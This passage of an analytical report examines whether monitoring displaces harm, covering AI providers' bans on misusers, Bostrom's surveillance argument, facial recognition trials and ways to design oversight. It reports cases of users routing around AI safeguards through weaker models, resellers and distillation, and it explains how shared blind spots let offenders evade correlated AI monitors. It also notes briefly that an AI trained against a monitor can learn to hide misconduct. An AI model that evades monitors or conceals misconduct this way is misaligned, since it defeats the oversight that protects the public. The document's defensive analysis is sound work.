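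Anthropic describes such a case in biology. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on a dangerous strain of bird flu. All of the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, which had less strict safeguards. Anthropic credits the classifiers on its stronger models with confining the researcher to these two. It judges that the two models gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have given.

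That is a plausible example of partial suppression, but Anthropic itself estimated how much help the researcher received, and the account mentions no failed attempt to use a stronger model. The protection also depended on the subject. A customer of the reseller that had more than a dozen clients used Opus 5, a far stronger model, to draft a whole grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus and the work could have had legitimate uses.

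Distillation could narrow the gap that makes this suppression possible. Anthropic found that a model trained on a leading model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the answers contain little about either subject. A model distilled from Claude does not keep Claude's safeguards. If its developer releases its parameters, no provider can ban the people who download it. Anthropic does not estimate how many months of progress the Chinese companies gained from Claude.

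A ban can also come after the user has built a working system, when the quality of the substitute no longer matters. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system uses AI models that run on its own computers. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to improve the system but did not affect the version already in use.

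### Why nobody can calculate a displacement rate

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people and later finds 50 of them misusing AI again. If it detects everyone who continues, then 5% continued. If it detects only one in ten, about 50% did, and if it detects only one in 20, about 100% did. The companies describe some of the people they found again, but they don't publish how many people they banned or how likely they are to detect someone who continues.

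The number of banned accounts is a very poor measure of how many people have lost access. One man in Bangladesh had 29 accounts, Alibaba had thousands, and a reseller's single account served more than a dozen customers.

An evaluator also cannot calculate a weighted displacement quotient. A provider can count the misuse it detects on its own service, but not requests sent to a competitor or to a model on a user's own computer. There is also no obvious control, because users everywhere can switch services and new models keep changing what all users can do.

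The published cases are also a selected group. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found between December 2025 and August 2026, not typical misuse. A persistent group that uses several models and hundreds of accounts is more likely to be included than a lone fraudster who gives up after losing an account, so the selection probably makes displacement look more common than it is. But the cases also leave out people who move to an open-weight model and are not detected again, which makes displacement look less common.

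A provider cannot tell from its own records whether someone has given up or successfully moved to another service, because both kinds of user disappear from them. When the ChatGPT user stopped asking about the Japanese campaign, OpenAI could have wrongly concluded that he had given up if he had not come back with a progress report.

Some bans may also have prevented little harm. In the hacking cases it reported in October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers abilities they could not have got from public sources. If that is right, the bans mainly slowed the attackers down. Anthropic's later cases suggest that bans could now prevent more harm, since the company says AI let one activist run a campaign that would once have needed a team.

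Anthropic came closer to a proper count when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. Because the search covered all the activity Anthropic could link to those institutions, it gives a better idea of what is typical than a collection of striking cases. To measure displacement, Anthropic would have to follow the same projects after cutting off their access, including any that continued on another company's model.

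## AI monitoring across many domains at once

Most of the authorities described so far could watch only some of the places an offender might go. The highway police in Fortaleza could not put a roadblock on every road, and an AI company cannot check requests that its former users send to a competitor. Wider monitoring has usually cost too much because people had to do it. If AI makes it cheap, an authority could watch most of these places at once, and offenders would have fewer unmonitored places to move to.

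### The argument for full coverage

The pickpocket in the earlier example stops stealing once police closely watch the market, the station and the depot at the same time, and AI could make that affordable. The same argument applies to methods. Firms in Ecuador could offset the extra revenue they reported on their tax returns by claiming higher costs, because the tax authority knew little about their costs. Software that checked suppliers' invoices as easily as card payments would have made this much riskier.

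Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police plans to use more of it, along with AI analysis of CCTV footage, despite budget constraints. According to Computer Weekly, the force has been expanding facial recognition while preparing to lose 1,700 officers and staff.

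The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), takes the argument furthest. He proposes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot monitor people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
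- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

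Punishing offenders afterwards would be little use in that world, and even very reliable prevention might fail. If 1,000 people try to use such a weapon and police have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Bostrom therefore argues that states would have to intercept practically everyone who began preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would classify what each wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. It might save money by reducing ordinary crime.

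He also calls for stronger global governance, partly because monitoring in one country could displace harm to another. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He considers even one such state unacceptable if a single biological attack could kill billions.

Bostrom leaves open whether governments should build this system and whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. He also treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument concerns acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, so it offers little support for watching people to catch minor offences. He also describes narrower protections, such as governments stopping laboratories from buying their own DNA synthesis machines and leaving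 the work to a few closely monitored providers.

### Privacy, power and lawful conduct

Bostrom concedes several of the main objections. Comprehensive surveillance could help despotic regimes prevent rebellion, or let an intolerant majority deny refuge to people with unusual lives or unpopular beliefs. People who thought everything they said was being recorded might become more guarded and conventional. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology that captured it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

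Some of these drawbacks have already appeared on a smaller scale. The checkpoints in Rajasthan kept sober drivers off the road as well as drunk ones. Cheaper monitoring also helps governments watch their critics, and Mali's intelligence service already has a surveillance system that a consultant built with help from an AI model.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to mass destruction by individuals, and warns about the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Bostrom accepts that the strength of his argument is roughly proportional to that probability, while surveillance would have downsides whether or not the hypothesis is true.

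One compromise would be to build the surveillance system only when a specific danger appears. Bostrom replies that countries can take decades to agree, whereas the time between a clear warning and a catastrophe could be short. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union achieved only limited nuclear disarmament even though both accepted that the danger was real. But if a government builds a surveillance system as a precaution, its successors could use it for other purposes.

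Campaigners make similar objections to the facial recognition that police already use. *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live Face Recognition* (Collings, 2026) describes a letter from eight organisations opposing a planned roll-out in the English Midlands. The London Assembly's *New report Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* says that London police use the technology disproportionately in areas with larger Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity populations. Displacement would make this uneven coverage less fair, because an offender can travel to an area without cameras while people who live near the cameras have to pass them every day.

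### The places left uncovered

Monitoring will usually leave gaps, and the offenders who find them are unlikely to be typical. When darknet markets closed, the users who moved to another one tended to be the heavier traders. Someone who depends on an illegal trade, or is strongly committed to a cause, has more reason to look for an unmonitored service.

Suppose 990 casual offenders each cause one unit of harm a year and ten determined offenders each cause 100. An authority monitors 95 of the 100 online services they could use. The casual offenders give up because searching for an unwatched service is too much trouble, while the determined offenders find one and carry on. The number of offenders falls by 99%, but the harm falls by only about half, from 1,990 units a year to 1,000.

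That could still make the remaining offenders easier to catch, since investigators would have only five services to search. But a service often lacks monitoring because its operator refuses it, or because there is no operator, as with an open-weight model on a user's own computer, so investigators may know where the gap is and be unable to do anything about it.

Less harm will move to the unwatched service if it is a poor substitute, such as a much weaker AI model. The darknet users had good substitutes, so their behaviour does not show what they would have done if 95% of the markets had closed.

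### Shared blind spots

An authority can monitor 50 domains cheaply by using the same AI model in all of them, but the monitoring will then have the same weaknesses in every domain. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best for each organisation that uses it, yet leave society worse off than independent, less consistent evaluators would, because its failures are correlated.

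Suppose an offender faces AI monitors in 50 domains, and each monitor misses 1% of the methods he might try. If he tries methods at random until one works, he needs 100 attempts on average in a single domain. If the monitors are unrelated, he has to search again in each domain, which takes about 5,000 attempts in total. If the monitors share a model, the first method that works may work in all 50 domains. An evaluator who tested each domain separately would find a 1% miss rate in both cases and could easily overlook the difference.

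Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. If a model gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the error is −0.7. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests that the models share much of their training data, have similar designs and go through similar training on human feedback.

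These correlations overstate how alike the models are. All forecasters face the same outcomes, so three people working independently who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen the answers to some questions during training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimated monoculture can almost disappear depending on the analyst's definition of independence and choice of models and questions.

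*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. This adjustment is needed because two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. The paper finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty did not explain much of it.

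Similarity between models matters when an authority uses one to check another. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful events and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those events get past both. If the second misses 70% of the events that the first misses, 7% get past both, so the second monitor adds much less protection than its accuracy suggests.

These papers used forecasting and benchmark questions, not monitors facing offenders trying to evade them, so any estimate of the problem's extent in real oversight is an extrapolation. A shared model also has an advantage, because once its operator finds a weakness, one correction can protect every domain. Whether sharing helps depends partly on whether the operator finds the weakness before offenders do.

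Shared errors can also harm innocent people. A 2022 study by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* also discusses, introduced a measure of how often different systems exclude the same people, rightly or wrongly. Someone whose legitimate work looks suspicious to one monitor might have trouble with his bank, internet provider and AI service at the same time.

### Offenders who adapt faster

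Most enforcement studies observed people who learned slowly how to avoid being caught, because each attempt risked a penalty. A driver in Rajasthan, for example, could find out whether police were checking a road only by risking a fine. Automated offenders can run thousands of tests, as one AI company did against Claude.

Suppose the operator of a monitor closes all known gaps every 30 days. Offenders who need 20 days to find a new gap can exploit it for ten days before the next update. If AI cuts their search to one day, they can exploit it for 29. The monitor then protects people for only one day in 30 instead of 20, even though it is no less accurate in ordinary tests. An operator who used AI to close gaps every day could restore most of the protection, so the outcome depends on which side is faster.

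Faster learning by offenders would also weaken residual deterrence and any diffusion of benefits that depends on their ignorance. Offenders could use a program to test every service each morning and learn which ones were safe to use. But thousands of tests would also leave records that an alert operator could use to identify an offender before he found a gap.

The studies of road checks and market inspections did not include offenders who used AI, so they cannot show how large this effect would be. When the monitored party is an AI system, training it against a monitor can teach it to hide misconduct rather than stop it.

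### More alerts than anyone can check

A monitor deters offenders only if someone acts on its alerts. If a domain has 10 million events a day, 100 of them harmful, an AI monitor that flags 99% of the harmful events and 0.1% of the harmless ones would issue 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Only about 1% of its alerts would concern real harm. Across 50 such domains, it would issue about 505,000 alerts a day, of which 4,950 would be true.

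If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the authority needs about 10,500 people working eight hours every day to check them all. With 1,000 people, it could check only 48,000 alerts a day and, choosing them at random, would find about 470 of the 5,000 harmful events. An offender's chance of being caught would then be about 9%, slightly less than the pickpocket's before police added any officers, even though the monitor flags 99% of offences.

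If the authority in this example acted on alerts without checking them, it would treat about 100 harmless events as harmful for each real offence, or about 500,000 harmless events a day. Bostrom suggests that the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after nuclear attacks had destroyed a few great cities. Few people would accept that ratio for shoplifting or tax evasion.

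The burden falls sharply if the monitor makes fewer false alerts. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives Britain's national requirement for facial recognition as fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, which matches the 0.1% in the example. The software Essex uses did much better when the National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, tested it. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a false-alert rate of 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800 images. The table applies these rates to the example and still assumes that the monitor flags 99% of harmful events.

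| False-alert rate | False alerts per domain each day | Share of alerts that are true | Alerts across 50 domains each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 505,000 |
| 1 in 5,700 | 1,750 | 5% | 93,000 |
| 1 in 57,000 | 175 | 36% | 14,000 |

The software also produced ten times as many false alerts when the watchlist was ten times as long. A police force that used the same cameras to look for more people would therefore have to handle more false alerts about innocent passers-by.

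A second AI model could check the alerts before they reach a person. If it passed on 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones in the original example, staff would receive about 9,700 alerts a day, nearly half of them true. But if the second model tended to make the same mistakes as the first and passed on half of the false alerts, staff would still receive about 255,000 a day. Ranking alerts by likely harm would also help, if the model rates the most serious offences as serious.

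Detection in the field may also fall well short of 99%. The National Physical Laboratory found that Essex Police's facial recognition software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist in its test. University of Cambridge researchers measured 50.7% when they tested the force's system with paid actors. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. The system recognised Black participants more often than those from other ethnic groups. Two offenders on the same watchlist could therefore face different risks of detection at the same camera, and the one at lower risk would have less reason to move.

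### What camera and facial recognition trials measured

Cameras reduce some crime even without AI. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found a modest but statistically significant fall in crime. The effect was largest and most consistent in car parks, although many car-park schemes also added lighting, fencing or guards. Schemes in which staff actively monitored the cameras had larger effects than those that only recorded footage. This gives some support to AI monitoring, since AI could watch thousands of screens that nobody has time for. But staff who watch live can also send help, which may explain part of the larger effect.

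The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says the reviewers also analysed displacement and diffusion. Their literature search ended in 2017, so any findings about ordinary cameras cannot show what happens when software identifies the people being filmed.

The most encouraging figures for live facial recognition come from Croydon, in south London. Police ran 24 operations there between October 2025 and March 2026, with cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, more than 470,000 people walked past, and police made 173 arrests with one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier.

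The force published no comparison area with these results and no measure of displacement. Crime may have fallen across London, or offenders may have moved to streets without cameras. The cameras also ran for so little time that it is hard to credit them with the whole fall. One arrest every 35 minutes implies about 100 hours of operation, roughly 2% of the six months. Preventing every crime in the area during those hours would hardly account for a 10.5% reduction on its own. The operations could have had a larger effect if offenders stayed away afterwards or the arrests removed people who would have offended often. About 39% of the offences behind the arrests had happened outside Croydon, so the arrests may also have prevented some crime elsewhere.

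The Croydon cameras operate only when officers are nearby to respond. This prevents a backlog of alerts, but monitoring another street then requires more officers, a need that AI was supposed to reduce.

The Cambridge researchers also examined whether the Essex deployments affected crime between January and June 2025. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition, says the researchers found no noticeable effect during or after deployment. Neither Big Brother Watch nor Biometric Update mentions a finding on displacement. If crime did not fall near the vans, the deployments probably displaced little crime.

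A trial at London railway stations had weaker results than Croydon's. Between February and July 2026, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and received one alert, which was false. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time. In Western Australia, police scanned more than 900,000 faces, received 209 alerts and made 79 arrests in the first three months. Neither set of results measures displacement.

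The lack of alerts at the London stations could mean that wanted people avoided the cameras, that few of them used those stations, or that the system failed to recognise them. When British Transport Police extended the trial to the Underground, it promised to announce each deployment, put up signs and offer alternative routes to people who did not want to be scanned. These measures protect privacy, but they also make it easy for wanted people to avoid the cameras, so the force cannot claim full coverage.

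### How far the policing evidence carries over

No study described so far tested monitoring that covered nearly every substitute. Bogotá added patrols to about 0.6% of its street segments, and police left other markets running when they closed AlphaBay and Hansa. Brazil's satellite alerts covered a vast area but only one kind of harm, and they still needed officers on the ground. The prediction that displacement would disappear if an authority watched everything closely therefore comes mainly from economic reasoning, not observation.

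The reassuring results on street crime also depend on obstacles that many online offenders do not face. A dealer in Jersey City risked violence if he moved to another corner, whereas someone who loses an AI account can open another or download a model from home. The booter and darknet closures are a closer comparison than hot spots policing, and trade usually recovered within days or weeks of those closures.

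Patrols also combine detection with response, but there may be nobody to send when an AI monitor detects a threat online. Results from patrols therefore provide little evidence of what alerts alone would achieve.

The policing studies also measure average reductions, which are not useful for assessing protection against the attacks that concern Bostrom. Preventing 16% of burglaries makes a city's residents safer, but if one attacker could kill millions, preventing 16% of attempts would leave the danger almost unchanged. Even a study that found no displacement on average could miss the one attacker who moved elsewhere.

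For ordinary crime, the evidence may weaken the case for watching everything. On the English bus fleet, vandalism decreased on every bus although only a few had cameras. Fitting cameras to the rest would probably have added little, at least while children believed that any bus might have one. Extending coverage is most valuable where offenders would otherwise move to unwatched places. If the benefits already spread to those places, the extra monitoring brings a much smaller gain for the money spent and the loss of privacy.

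## Designing oversight that accounts for displacement

Anyone planning a monitoring system has to choose what to watch before knowing how offenders will respond. The planner can still estimate where offenders could go and how much harm they would do there, and later check whether they went there.

### Weighing displaced harm

Counting incidents can mislead when displaced incidents do more or less harm than the ones they replace. A harm-weighted account corrects for this:

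net benefit = harm prevented − sum of (each displaced amount × its relative harm)

Relative harm is the harm from one displaced incident divided by the harm from one original incident. Any diffusion of benefits counts as extra harm prevented.

Suppose monitoring prevents 100 incidents on one online service and 60 reappear elsewhere. If each displaced incident does half as much harm as a prevented one, the net benefit is 100 − (60 × 0.5) = 70. If each does twice as much, it is 100 − (60 × 2) = −20, and the public would have been better off without the monitoring. The weighted displacement quotient is −0.6 in both cases, because it counts incidents without regard to their severity.

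The monitoring leaves total harm unchanged if each displaced incident does about 1.7 times the harm of an original one (100 divided by 60). A planner who cannot estimate relative harm exactly may still be able to judge whether it is above or below this ratio.

Offenders may also move in several directions. If 40 of the 60 displaced incidents involve a weaker AI model and each does half the harm of an original incident, while the other 20 are blackmail and each does three times the harm, the net benefit is 100 − 20 − 60 = 20. The 20 blackmail incidents cancel three times as much of the benefit as the other 40.

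No experiment can settle how much worse blackmail is than fraud, so a planner has to decide how much weight to give each harm. The planner should do this before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick weights that make the system look good.

### Choosing what to monitor

The list of substitutes should cover all six forms of displacement, from a new place to a new offender. Records of past offences show only what offenders already use, but investigators, people who have been caught and testers paid to get round the monitor can suggest what is missing. The list also needs regular updating. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a post from the security company Okta, describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and exploit free trial credits to resell access.

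The next step is to estimate how useful each substitute would be to the offender, after accounting for the difficulty of switching. Suppose a fraudster writes scam messages with an AI company's newest model.

| What he uses | Takes from victims each day | Cost of switching, per day | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| The same company's older model | £90 | £0 | £90 |
| A rival company's model | £95 | £10 | £85 |
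| The newest model, through a reseller | £100 | £20 | £80 |
| An open-weight model | £60 | £20 | £40 |
| No AI | £30 | £0 | £30 |

If the company makes only its newest model useless to him, he switches to the older one and his victims lose £90 a day. If it covers the older model too, he goes to the rival and they lose £95. If the rival does the same, he finds a reseller and they lose £100, as much as before the monitoring began. Their losses fall to £60 only when the companies also deal with resellers. Companies therefore need to cover close substitutes together, because covering only some of them may achieve almost nothing.

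Each one also needs a minimum intensity. In this model, the fraudster leaves a service once the daily chance of being caught exceeds

(what he keeps there − what he keeps from the best unmonitored option) ÷ cost of being caught

If a ban costs him £50 for a new identity and account, the result for the newest model is (100 − 40) ÷ 50, or 120%. Even a ban every evening would not be enough, because he would still make £50 a day, more than he could with an open-weight model. If identity checks made it cost £150 to return, a 40% daily chance of a ban would be enough. A company whose banned users keep coming back may therefore gain more from making it harder to return than from improving its classifier.

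Once every close substitute has its minimum level of monitoring, the planner should vary the remaining monitoring unpredictably, as the trials in Rajasthan and Chile suggest. An AI company could randomly change which conversations its staff review and which extra checks it runs. A detector that never changes is easier to defeat by repeated testing. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

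Chile's fish vendors also learned from each inspection, which is a reason not to tell a blocked user exactly what triggered the block. But someone blocked by mistake needs an explanation to appeal. One compromise is to give the user a general reason and let an independent reviewer see the details.

Finally, some staff should have no fixed assignment, so that they can follow offenders who move. They should start with the alternatives that offenders would find most attractive, which may not be the nearest, as with drug routes in Mexico.

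### Testing a rollout

Evaluators should specify the catchment area before they see results, as Blattman and colleagues did with their distance bands in Bogotá. Otherwise they could keep searching until they found a place where harm had risen, or stop before finding one. For an online system, the catchment area is the list of substitutes from the planning stage.

An authority that cannot start monitoring every service at once can choose the order at random and use the services still waiting as controls. However, offenders may move to those services, making the monitoring look more effective than it is. Displacement can distort policing trials in the same way.

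One solution is to group services that are close substitutes and randomly assign how many services the authority monitors in each group. The table shows the expected results for a group of three services if monitoring removes 30 incidents from each service it covers, and either none or two-thirds of those incidents move to unmonitored services in the group.

| Services monitored | Total incidents if none move | Total incidents if two-thirds move |
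|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 |
| One | 270 | 290 |
| Two | 240 | 280 |
| All three | 210 | 210 |

Without displacement, covering each extra service reduces the total by 30. With displacement, covering the first two reduces the total by only 10 each and covering the third reduces it by 70, assuming offenders then give up instead of moving outside the group of services. A trial like this would directly test the prediction that covering nearly all close substitutes suppresses harm.

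The trial would need enough groups to make a low p-value possible. If a lottery picks three of six groups to start first, it has only 20 possible results, so the p-value cannot be lower than 5%. With four of eight groups starting first, there are 70 possible results and the lowest p-value is about 1.4%. Adding users to each service does not change these limits.

The measure of harm should come from a source that the monitor's operator does not control. A study of scams could use banks' fraud records and a survey of victims. The study in Chile used mystery shoppers. Some catastrophes are too rare to appear in a trial, but testers could try to get dangerous help from the monitored services and their substitutes, and record how far they get.

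Evaluators should measure unmonitored services in the same way as monitored ones, starting well before the launch. A year of earlier data would help them recognise seasonal changes.

Counts of detections or bans cannot show success, because they depend on both the amount of misuse and the share that the provider detects. Suppose a company bans 1,000 of the 10,000 people who misuse its model, and bans 2,000 the following year. Those 2,000 could be 10% of 20,000 people, in which case misuse has doubled, or 40% of 5,000, in which case it has halved. A fall in bans could likewise reflect less misuse or poorer detection.

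The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists OpenAI's reports on operations the company has disrupted. Publishing such reports is evidence that the company is open, but not that harm has fallen.

### What AI providers tell each other

A company that bans a user can warn others to look out for him. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the six members of this industry-supported non-profit signed in March 2025. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

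- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or hacking

Members may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Neither document gives figures on how much they share or how many banned users the sharing has helped them find. The restriction to safety and security also probably leaves out most ordinary fraud, where many banned users could easily switch provider.

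Companies also share information outside the agreement. In its October 2025 cases, OpenAI passed technical details of several hacking operations to industry partners. Anthropic's public report on an influence operation helped OpenAI recognise a group it had already banned.

Competition law limits this cooperation because it restricts agreements between rivals. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect distillation. But according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation.

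Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is to cooperation between AI companies. The American competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, and AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that they had not replaced them by mid-2026. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

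The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that two senators introduced in July, would exempt some information sharing from antitrust law. To qualify, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed security risk. The list includes help with weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and distillation by certain foreign countries, but not ordinary fraud. The exemption would not permit boycotts. An agreement that every company must refuse anyone whom one of them has banned might count as a boycott, so it would be safer for companies to share evidence and each decide whom to refuse. The Just Security article supports the bill, which its writers helped to shape.

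The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that exchange details of cyberattacks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposed it as a model for AI, but *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that existing protections may not cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as planting harmful examples in a model's training data. The 2015 law will also expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

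Companies have commercial reasons for caution too. A report of a weakness may help a rival, and AI Central warns that a company that helps set a shared safety threshold can influence when its competitors release their models. Many places where banned users might go are outside the Forum. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated organisation for sharing information about AI security, while Meserole thinks it would be faster to build on existing channels. Which companies take part matters most for displacement, and the Forum plans to try sharing with non-members.

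Privacy is harder to protect when the aim is to recognise a particular person. Defense One (2026) notes that shared data on cyberattacks often includes personal or proprietary information. *AI Security Priorities* suggests removing names, combining records and limiting access. These methods suit a report about a new jailbreak, but a provider cannot recognise a banned fraudster from anonymous, combined records. Just Security cites a proposal to share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a code calculated from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other, but a user can avoid an exact match by changing one word.

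Companies that share information about banned users can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly bans 50 people and five other companies copy its list, those people lose access to all six services. A company that receives such information should therefore investigate the user, not ban them automatically.

Measuring displacement requires less personal information than catching offenders, because totals are enough. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people, and a neutral body compares hashes of their email addresses with a rival's records. If 40 of them were misusing the rival's service in the month before the ban and 100 in the month after, the rise of 60 suggests displacement. A comparison with similar users who have not yet been banned would show how much of the rise might have happened anyway. This method would miss anyone who used a new address, but it would provide better evidence than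 a few striking cases.

### Removing the opportunity or the demand

Monitoring affects only the AI services it covers, while a measure at a later stage can affect offenders whichever service they use. The fraudster in the example needs a way to receive his victims' money, with or without AI. If banks blocked half of these payments, he would take £50 a day with the newest model instead of £100. That is slightly less than the £60 he would take if all four close substitutes were monitored.

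The two measures work better together. With half the payments blocked, he would take in only £30 a day using an open-weight model and spend £20 to run it, leaving £10. He would make £15 without AI, so he would do better not to use it, and his victims would then lose £15 a day. He might still ask them to pay in cryptocurrency, as booters did after PayPal closed their accounts, so a planner also has to look for substitutes for the blocked payments.

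Removing an opportunity can be simple. Anthropic describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Developers could protect these credentials from such a search by keeping them out of their apps, without anyone monitoring users. He also collected access codes from the software site GitHub, so closing one source would not have been enough.

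Another option is to reduce demand, as in the consumer campaign that Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested in Chile. This may work less well for AI misuse, where the person using the service is often the offender. A campaign that taught the public to recognise scams would be closer to the Chilean one, since it would lower fraudsters' income whichever AI model they used.

### When to stop adding coverage

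An authority should stop extending monitoring when the next extension would cause more harm, through false accusations, loss of privacy and use of staff time, than it would prevent after accounting for displacement. The calculation has to include people who use a service to protect themselves. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. Suppose a service receives 100 requests from scammers and 300 from people checking suspicious messages, and can choose between three filters.

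| Filter | Scammers' requests blocked | Genuine requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70 | 3 |
| Medium | 90 | 15 |
| Strict | 95 | 60 |

Moving from the loose filter to the medium one blocks 20 more requests from scammers and 12 more genuine ones. Moving from medium to strict blocks five more from scammers and 45 more genuine ones. If scammers get three-fifths of their blocked requests answered elsewhere, the strict filter keeps only two more from being answered, and some of the 45 extra people it blocks may lose money because they could not check a message. The company should probably stop at the medium filter.

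Staff time also limits coverage. When an authority adds services without adding staff, they are less likely to check each alert, as in the example where 1,000 people could check fewer than a tenth of the alerts from 50 domains. The authority should not add services if that would reduce monitoring of its existing ones below their minimum intensity.

The authority should judge close substitutes as a group. In the fraudster example, victims' daily losses rose from £90 to £95 when the company extended its monitoring to the older model. A planner who judged each extension separately would have stopped there and missed the much larger gain from covering the whole group. If one of the substitutes cannot be monitored, the money may do more good at a later stage, such as payments.

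Privacy is hard to value because monitoring affects everyone on a service, including people who never misuse it. A legislature can instead limit in advance what the authority may collect and how long it may keep the data. It can also set a date when monitoring will end unless an independent evaluation shows that it still reduces total harm.

### Which rules have support from trials

The evidence for these rules varies widely, and none of the trials involved monitoring AI services.

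| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Vary places and times | Randomised trials in Rajasthan and Chile |
| Reduce demand | The Chilean trial, and a comparison of countries for Britain's adverts about booters |
| Draw lots for the start and measure harm independently | Standard trial methods; Bogotá used a lottery and Chile used mystery shoppers |
| Look beyond neighbouring places | Observational studies of Mexican drug routes and Philippine customs |
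| Make it costly to return | Observational studies of darknet sellers after the Hansa operation |
| Cover close substitutes together, at a minimum intensity | Economic reasoning |
| Keep a reserve | Inference from cases where offenders moved |
| Share signals between providers | Individual cases, with no measure of the effect on harm |

The rule on variation has the strongest support, but it still needs care. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if offenders take time to learn about enforcement, police can concentrate on the most productive place in the meantime.

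### Is monitoring pointless if offenders can move?

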